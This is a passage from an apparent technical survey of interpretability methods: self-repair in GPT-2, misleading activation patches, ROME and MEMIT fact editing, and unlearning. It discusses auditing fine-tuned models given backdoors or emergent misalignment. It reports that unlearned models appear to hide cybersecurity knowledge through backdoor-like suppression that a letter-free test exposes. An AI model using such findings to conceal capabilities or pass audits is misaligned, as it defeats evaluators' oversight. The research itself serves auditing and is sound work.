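Neurons also proved useful for finding out how fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, has changed it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a certain trigger. Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more widely. Others had acquired a trait through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up the trait from another model's seemingly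 unrelated output.

The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour, and Shone and Dunlap used it to build auditing methods that find such behaviour from the model's weights. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from the original training. If that holds for production models, an engineer whose model started misbehaving after an update can start with the neurons that the update changed most, using labels from the older version as a first guess at what they do. Features from a learned dictionary can't be matched across versions this directly unless the dictionary also fits the updated model, which the engineer would have to check.

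## Switching off or replacing a part: two ways the test misleads

A search through neurons or features produces a list of candidates, which engineers usually test by ablating or patching them, but both tests can mislead. Because of self-repair, ablating the part that contributes most to an output may barely change that output. Patching a direction may change the output exactly as the engineer predicted, even though the model never uses that direction on ordinary text. Much of the evidence for both errors comes from one simple task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

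### Heads that take over in GPT-2

After a clause saying that Mary and John went to the store, the model should complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measures performance on this task as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2's average difference was 3.56, and it gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

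Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that write the name. This method changes what one part sends to another along chosen routes and leaves its other effects alone. They found three late heads, which they called name mover heads. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mainly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. In a test on many names, the copied name was among the five tokens these heads promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

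The researchers then ablated all three heads at once, replacing each one's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. These averages keep the grammar of the sentence but lose the information about which name belongs at the end. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When the researchers repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads writing the right name and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John".

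An engineer who ablated the three name movers and looked only at the answer would conclude that they hardly matter. Accounting for the backups doesn't fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues included them in their final circuit of 26 heads and searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. For the worst set they found, the two scores differed by 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference.

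### Direct and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate two things that "importance" can mean. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the score when all later parts are free to respond. The direct effect is the change when every other part keeps the value it had in the intact run. If $a$ is a part's normal output, $\tilde a$ its replacement and $s$ the score, then

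$$\text{TE} = s(\tilde a) - s(a), \qquad \text{DE} = s(\tilde a \mid \text{other parts held}) - s(a)$$

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's score, and later parts restore 2 when an engineer removes it. Removing the head has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of −1, so self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. An engineer who judges importance by ablation alone will rate this head at 1, below a head that adds only 1.5 but whose loss no later part makes up for.

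The direct effect counts only what a part writes straight into the final logits, so it misses parts that work through others. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. A gap between the total and direct effects therefore suggests self-repair only in parts that contribute directly to the answer, most of which are late in the model.

They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played (baseball). They ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra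 effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. The responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so it learns not to depend on any one of them. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

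Removing a whole layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of their models. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, and found self-repair for many late heads across several model families. The amount varied enormously between tokens, with later parts restoring anywhere from almost none of the head's contribution to more than all of it. In the latter case, removing a helpful head made the right token more likely. An engineer therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation result by a fixed number.

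### What restores the score

Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length, a step called layer normalisation. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, and dividing by the smaller number $S'$ magnifies everything that remains. For a head with no later layers to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda derive

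$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 20, the head's direct effect is −0.5, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. The first term is +0.4 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.11. The 2% change in length hides nearly four fifths of the head's contribution, even though no other part behaves differently.

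By a rough measure, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The kind of ablation also matters. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined closely, setting the output to zero shortened the stream on every token they kept, while replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text did so on about 91% of tokens. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation factor at its intact value.

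Some of the remaining repair comes from neurons that normally subtract part of what the head adds. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron then subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest repairer among the final layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But these neurons change with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens, so an engineer can't find the responsible neurons once and disable them everywhere.

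A real backup and a subtracting neuron can look identical in an ablation test. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score and the rest of the model adds 4. In one model, a later part adds 2 only when the head is missing. In another, a later part subtracts 2 only when the head is present. The table gives the score after each intervention.

| Intervention | Model with a backup | Model with a counterweight |
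|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 |
| Head ablated | 6 | 4 |
| Later part ablated | 7 | 7 |
| Both ablated | 4 | 4 |
| Head ablated, later part held at its intact output | 4 | 2 |

Ablating the head lowers the score by 1 in both models. If the later part is held fixed, the score drops by 3 in both, which is the head's direct effect. Ablating only the later part distinguishes the models, because it leaves the score unchanged in the model with a backup and raises it by 2 in the model with a counterweight. To eliminate the behaviour, an engineer has to remove both parts if the later one is a backup. If it is a counterweight, removing it as well as the head achieves nothing further, and 1 is a fair measure of what the head adds to the final answer after the counterweight's response.

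Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly the work of counterweights. They asked four open chat models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just removing this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, to −1, its value for the opposite statement. If a backup switches on when the signal fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If a counterweight responds in proportion, the contribution of a later part $r$ should follow a straight line:

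$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The straight line fitted well. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as expected for a counterweight. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of each part's range. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among all repairing parts could be quite different.

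The formula also suggests that backups and counterweights may often be the same thing. If a head adds 2 based on other evidence ($\text{own}_r = 2$) and subtracts 2 in response to the name movers ($\gamma_r = -2$), it contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 when their signal is removed. It would look like a dormant backup that becomes active after the ablation, although it responds to its input in the same way in both cases. This fits Rushing and Nanda's observation that the backup name movers copied names on ordinary text, even without ablation.

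### Looking for backups after the main parts are gone

An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know what will sustain it once the first parts are gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, point out that testing single parts in the intact model doesn't always reveal this, because ablating a completely dormant backup there has no effect, just like ablating an irrelevant head. So they ablate every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. In the table, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 2, while the counterweight's shrinks from 2 to 0.

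In their version of GPT-2's name task, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Their ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the documented backups ranked slightly worse than chance, so the method had found heads that compensate for the name movers in particular rather than heads that react to any disturbance. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected completed a circuit better than adding random heads did.

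The test takes only two extra runs per candidate, but the engineer has to know the main parts already, and one round may not be enough. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads from Pythia-410M, one after another, that retrieve information from earlier text. Copy suppression, which counteracts such heads, weakened with each removal and had almost vanished by the tenth. How much self-repair an engineer sees therefore depends on how many of the cooperating heads have already been removed.

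Preventing the response by cutting a single connection is also hard. When the researchers removed only what the retrieval heads sent directly to selected backup heads, the backups did not compensate as they had after a full ablation. To measure a part's effect without compensation, the engineer has to hold the later parts at the values they have in the intact model.

### A direction that works but isn't used

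The opposite error arises when an engineer patches one direction instead of a whole part. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activations on two texts and $d$ is a unit vector, patching from A into B along $d$ gives

$$x_B^{\text{new}} = x_B + (d \cdot x_A - d \cdot x_B)\,d$$

This patch copies the readout along $d$ and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the answer through a normally dormant pathway.

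For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The *unread* coordinate is 1 when Mary's name comes first and −1 when John's does, but no later part reads it, and the model gets the order of the names from another layer. The *dormant* coordinate is 0 on every text, although later parts would add twice its value to the score if it changed. The activation is therefore (1, 0) on a Mary-first text and (−1, 0) on a John-first text.

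Patching the unread coordinate from the Mary-first text into the John-first text gives (1, 0), and the score doesn't change because nothing reads that coordinate. Patching the dormant coordinate replaces 0 with 0. Patching both also gives (1, 0), so this layer isn't passing on the order of the names. The engineer might instead patch along the diagonal, $d = (0.71,\ 0.71)$. The readout is 0.71 on the Mary-first text and −0.71 on the John-first text, so the patch adds 1.41 times $d$, or (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). The texts differ only in the unread coordinate, but the score rises by 2 because the patch changes the dormant coordinate from 0 to 1. The engineer would conclude that the diagonal represents the order of the names, although no text produces the activation (0, 1).

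A person is unlikely to pick the diagonal by accident, but an algorithm that searches for directions with a strong effect can easily find it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common method of this kind, uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output in the desired way. MLPs have many unread directions that DAS can use. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with only 768 dimensions. Neuron space therefore has a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, called the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$, in which changes cancel out before they reach the stream.

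Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the name task to find where GPT-2 represents which name came first. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and to the residual stream just after it. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
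|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction seems to account for almost half of the logit difference, but most of its effect disappears when the part of the direction that cannot influence the output is removed. Patching the whole MLP also makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Everything that earlier layers contribute at that token must pass through the stream, so the signal can't bypass a patch there as it bypasses the MLP.

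Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the layer learned in training. In GPT-2 XL, similar directions could change the model's answer to a factual prompt, so patching can mislead people who use it to decide where to edit a fact.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

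Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think these directions reflect how information is actually spread across a network. Nothing in training pushes activations out of the null space, so a direction the model really uses may lie partly inside it.

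They support this with a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The third value clearly carries the signal. If the input is 1 and an engineer patches in the third value from a run with input 5, the output becomes 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the null-space part of this direction, the output reached only 1.8. The test that classified the MLP direction as an illusion would therefore classify this correct direction as one too.

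This counterexample is weaker than it looks because it depends on the length of the vector left after removing the null-space part. That vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than a unit vector, so patching along it gives a small effect. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1. The rescaled patch gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, which is the full effect, though they think the rescaling makes their objection stronger. But the network's misleading diagonal direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling. With only one output, every direction that affects it becomes the same vector after these steps, so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones. We therefore can't use this example to draw conclusions about GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues also say that the labels in their small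 network are artificial, since rotating the hidden values can turn the misleading direction into the faithful one.

Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Their own studies routinely reach much higher rates, about 85% in one case. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several parts often share a signal, so a single part that shifts the logit difference by half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer. Both points are reasonable. Requiring a patch to change the answer would have ruled out this misleading patch, but not the misleading factual patches in GPT-2 XL, which did change answers.

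The null-space test is therefore a reason for suspicion, not a proof. The reply does less to weaken the other evidence, which is that patching the whole MLP doesn't transfer the order of the names and that the search succeeds even when the weights are random. The MLP may still contain two real signals that cancel each other out, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in layer after layer. For an engineer, the purpose of the patch matters more than the choice of word. A patch that works through a dormant pathway may do perfectly well for controlling the output, but an engineer who uses it to find the cause of a fault will be looking in the wrong place.

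### Activations outside the normal range

The activation (0, 1) in the example never occurs naturally, and this problem is a general one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce such activations, and noted that some experiments multiply features by as much as 15. Strong steering carries the same risk. An unnatural activation may be harmless if later layers are unaffected by what is unusual about it, or it may set off computations that the model never performs on real text. Ablation can have this problem too. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some self-repair is merely a side effect of putting a model into a state that no input could produce.

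One precaution is to measure how far the new activation lies from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses a distance that accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags distant activations and labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score. But a patch that works through the model's normal computation should also have a large effect, so the size of the effect can't show which pathway produced it.

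Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such precautions by building hidden pathways into four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models answered as before, but an intervention could activate them. Repeating an intervention with the pathways disabled showed exactly when it had produced the right answer in the wrong way. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

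Distance from normal activations at the patched point was a poor guide to whether an intervention had worked through a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, interventions that had done so were usually closer to normal activations than those that had worked properly, probably because a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision. The kind of distance used in *reward-lens* did better in some settings and worse than chance in others.

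Checking what happened after the patch worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the normal range of every later MLP neuron on prompts with the same answer. They then repeated the intervention with each neuron forced to stay within its range, and measured how much of the decision disappeared:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{typical } |D|}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution, and $D$ is the logit difference after the intervention. If $D$ is 4, falls to 0.5 when the neurons are clamped, and is typically 3.5 on normal prompts, then HPC is 1, meaning that unusual activity contributed as much as the entire logit difference on a typical normal prompt. When the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, a random wrong-pathway success scored higher than a random genuine one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the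 model and task. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, this figure dropped to 39% to 70% in the three larger models. A version that also tested for unusual combinations helped in some of these cases, but no method was reliable on Qwen's pronoun task.

The experiment also confirmed that automated searches are especially prone to this error. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, hidden pathways were mainly responsible for 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2, they then changed the search to penalize unusual activity in later layers. This cut the share of successes that came mainly from hidden pathways from nearly all to under 5%, and the search still succeeded on almost 90% of examples. The penalty did not help when they barred DAS from the directions the model really uses.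 DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on the pronoun task still came from hidden pathways. An engineer should therefore be wary of an effect that appears only after the search has excluded the obvious directions.

None of this shows how common such pathways are in unmodified models. In those models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions had an HPC above 1, except in some tests of Qwen2.5-7B where the search could not use the most obvious directions. In one of these, on subject-verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes exceeded the threshold. The low figures are only partly reassuring, because the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that worked through unusual combinations. Clamping can also trigger self-repair, since later parts may respond to the clamped neurons as they do to an ablated head. An engineer can compare a suspicious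 result with a patch of the whole part, which produced no suspicious results at the same point in Qwen.

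## Editing or deleting one fact

An activation patch lasts for a single run, so a developer who wants to permanently stop a production model from giving one wrong answer needs to change its parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected sentence can do this, but it often changes answers about other subjects too. Researchers have therefore tried to find the weights that store one fact and change only those.

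### Causal tracing

The best-known attempt is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". To find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs:

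1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that activation $h$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ that it brings back:

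$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{corrupted, } h \text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), adding noise to "The Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.301, that activation's effect would be 0.3. Researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once, so a trace points to a range of layers rather than an exact layer.

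Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. As Meng and colleagues expected, the last layers mattered at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They also found an unexpected second site much earlier, at the last token of the subject. Restoring the residual stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

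They checked the role of the MLPs by restoring an early activation while holding the later MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, whereas holding attention in its corrupted state did not cause this loss. From this they proposed that the middle MLPs look up properties of the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

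### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME changes one matrix, the $W_{\text{out}}$ of a single middle MLP. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a lookup table. The neuron outputs are a key $k$, and the value stored under that key is the vector $v = W_{\text{out}}k$, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.

To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key and a value, before changing any weights. For the key $k_*$, it puts each of 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, records the neuron outputs at the name's last token, and averages them. For the value, it uses gradient descent to find a vector $v_*$ that makes "Paris" the likely answer when substituted for the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

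The last step stores the new value under the key:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{out}} + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_{\text{out}}k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how strongly the neurons are active, and which are active together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that map $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, $W_{\text{new}}$ changes the other stored values least in total squared error. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning it is one column vector times one row vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this unusual structure can help someone who has the weights identify the edited layer.

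ROME's rank-one edit is confined to one layer, but it generally changes every neuron in that layer by adding some multiple of the vector $\Lambda$ to the neuron's output vector.

MEMIT, which the same group published later in 2022 as *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends this to thousands of facts at once. It solves for all the new keys and values together and spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it edits six layers. The first layer supplies a sixth of the needed change, the next supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one about 99% of the time.

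### Interference with other facts

The edit also affects every other input whose key overlaps with $k_*$. For a key $k$, the MLP's output changes by

$$\Delta(k) = (v_* - W_{\text{out}}k_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

If the neurons' outputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, $C$ cancels from the fraction. If the keys also have length 1, the fraction is the dot product $k_* \cdot k$. An input whose key has a dot product of 0.2 with the edited key therefore receives 20% of the change.

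Whether 20% matters depends on how strongly the model favored "Seattle" before the edit. Suppose the edit raises the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Seattle" by 10 for the Space Needle, from −6 to 4, and that later layers respond in proportion. For another Seattle landmark with an overlap of 0.2, the difference rises by 2. If it starts at −6, it ends at −4 and the model still answers "Seattle". If it starts at −1, because the landmark is obscure, it ends at 1 and the model answers "Paris".

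The matrix $C$ reduces this interference for keys that are common in the sample. If the landmark's key lies along a direction four times as strong in $C$ as the perpendicular directions, the landmark's share of the change falls from 20% to about 5%. Subjects that rarely appear on Wikipedia, possibly including a company's own products, contribute almost nothing to $C$ and get little of this protection.

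To measure interference, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts with rephrasings of each and questions about similar subjects. They edited GPT-2 XL with 7,500 of these facts, one at a time. The first two columns of numbers in the table show how often the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often the right answer for similar subjects was still more probable than the new one.

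| Method | Edited question | Rephrased | Similar subjects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Changing neurons chosen by attribution | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME clearly does best here. Editing a fact through a few selected neurons hardly worked. On an older benchmark, which tests unrelated facts instead of similar ones, every method scored between 23% and 25%, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model. Testing only unrelated facts would therefore have missed nearly all the damage from fine-tuning.

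The figure for similar subjects still understates ROME's interference, because it counts only answers that flip. For those subjects, the average margin between the right answer and the new one also shrank, from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and from 7.3 to 5.2 in GPT-J.

### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

When Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit at different layers and tokens, edits generalised best in the middle layers at the subject's last token. This seemed to confirm the tracing results, which had pointed to the same place. But they compared averages over many facts, which don't show whether a developer fixing one fact can use its trace to choose the layer to edit.

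Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at nine different layers, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Editing at layer 6 still worked on these facts, and the average score across all facts was 99%. At that layer, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

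The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages may make tracing look slightly worse than it is. ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others. But they found the same pattern with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. Whatever the exact percentages, a developer should still edit layer 6 even if a trace points to layer 17.

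They also tested whether tracing was more useful for four other versions of the editing problem. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the *right* answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost what tracing itself measures. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. Some later work skips the tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests methods for editing a model's moral judgements, applied ROME at the default layer of an editing library.

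One explanation is that all layers write to the same residual stream, so an edit at layer 6 can add enough of "Paris" to outweigh whatever layer 17 adds for "Seattle". A developer who only wants a different answer can therefore override a fact without finding where it is stored. But this also makes a successful edit weak evidence about where the model had stored the old fact, which may still be there.

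### Related facts, repeated edits and realistic tests

ROME's edits work in one direction only, whereas a person who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would also revise their list of Seattle's landmarks. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This may be because the second sentence has a different subject, and so a different key in the lookup table.

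An edited model may also generate new false statements that fit the edit. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Other methods left the model inconsistent. After one of them, it described him as working in medicine in some contexts and as the discoverer of polonium in others. The text produced after ROME's edit is more coherent, but a developer who corrects one false statement could easily introduce several others.

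In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that follow from it. Their benchmark has 5,000 edits, each with questions about what should change and what should stay the same. For example, a model edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also identify him as a sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. The editing methods they tested often failed to make these related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, scored best.

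Repeated edits make interference worse. Suppose an unrelated fact's key overlaps each edited key by 0.02, so that each edit shifts that fact by 2% of the change it makes to its target. After 1,000 edits of similar size, the shifts add up to about $0.02 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.63$ of a full change if their directions are unrelated, or 20 full changes if they all point the same way. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found damage of this kind in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. As they applied ROME or MEMIT to one fact after another, the model slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, then collapsed abruptly.

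Even the scores for single edits may be far too high. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing methods on widely used question-answering datasets and let the models generate their answers freely. The methods succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. They mainly blame teacher forcing, a testing practice that supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer. If the new answer is "Buenos Aires" and the edited model would output "Lima", the test marks the first token wrong but still supplies "Buenos", and the model's next token, "Aires", counts as correct. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it misses any contradiction or nonsense that follows. When they applied edits one after another, the methods failed drastically by 1,000 edits.

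The strongest argument for editing is that interference can be reduced mathematically. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes from each update the part that lies along the keys of a large sample of existing knowledge. If the Seattle landmark is in that sample, its share of the change drops from 20% to zero. In tests with thousands of successive edits, adding this step to earlier methods improved their performance by more than a third on average, so the collapse under repeated edits is at least partly a flaw of particular methods. But the step protects only what the sample covers, and within the sample it also protects facts that should change as a consequence of the edit. If the sample includes the list of Seattle's landmarks, AlphaEdit will protect the outdated entry for the Space Needle.

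### Making a model lose a fact

To delete a fact, a developer has to deal with all the mechanisms that support it, and there are usually many. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that models answer prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding up several independent mechanisms of different kinds, which all favour the right answer. If four mechanisms each add 1 to the logit of "Italy" and the next-best country has a logit of 1.5, "Italy" still has the highest logit after any two are removed.

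In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg repeatedly patched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B to find the smallest set of layers that could produce a given fact about a subject. These sets often skipped layers, and the models had redundant ways to retrieve the fact. Deleting the fact from one unbroken block of layers may therefore leave the model another way to retrieve it.

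Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work. The probability of the right answer declined gradually as they removed more of the relevant neurons, which one would expect if many small contributions add up to it.

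Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so an engineer can identify what supports it even though no single neuron holds it. This also makes the fact hard to delete cleanly. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that help the model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered with Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, because the remaining neurons still supplied enough context for a plausible guess. According to 凤凰网, the researchers suspect that some hallucinations, in which a model confidently states something false, arise this way. Deleting a fact may therefore replace a correct answer with a false one, and the changed neurons probably also help with other questions about Latin American literature.

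### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning methods try to remove a whole body of knowledge by further training. Developers can use them to make an open model less helpful to hackers before releasing it. They commonly judge the result with WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. A model that has lost the knowledge should score no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

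Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models that other researchers had put through unlearning and released publicly. On the usual test, in which the model picks A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave the text of the four answers. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that, by this measure, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

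Examining the neurons helped explain the difference. In some models, the training appeared to have created something like a backdoor, which disrupts the model's normal processing when it reads text about cybersecurity. Other models seemed to work out the answer as before but suppress it shortly before the output. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test were the ones that seemed to create the backdoor-like disruption. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

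Ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is easier than producing it unprompted, so these models may be less useful to an attacker than the originals. The other nine may have lost the knowledge, or may still contain it in a form that this comparison doesn't detect, so a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

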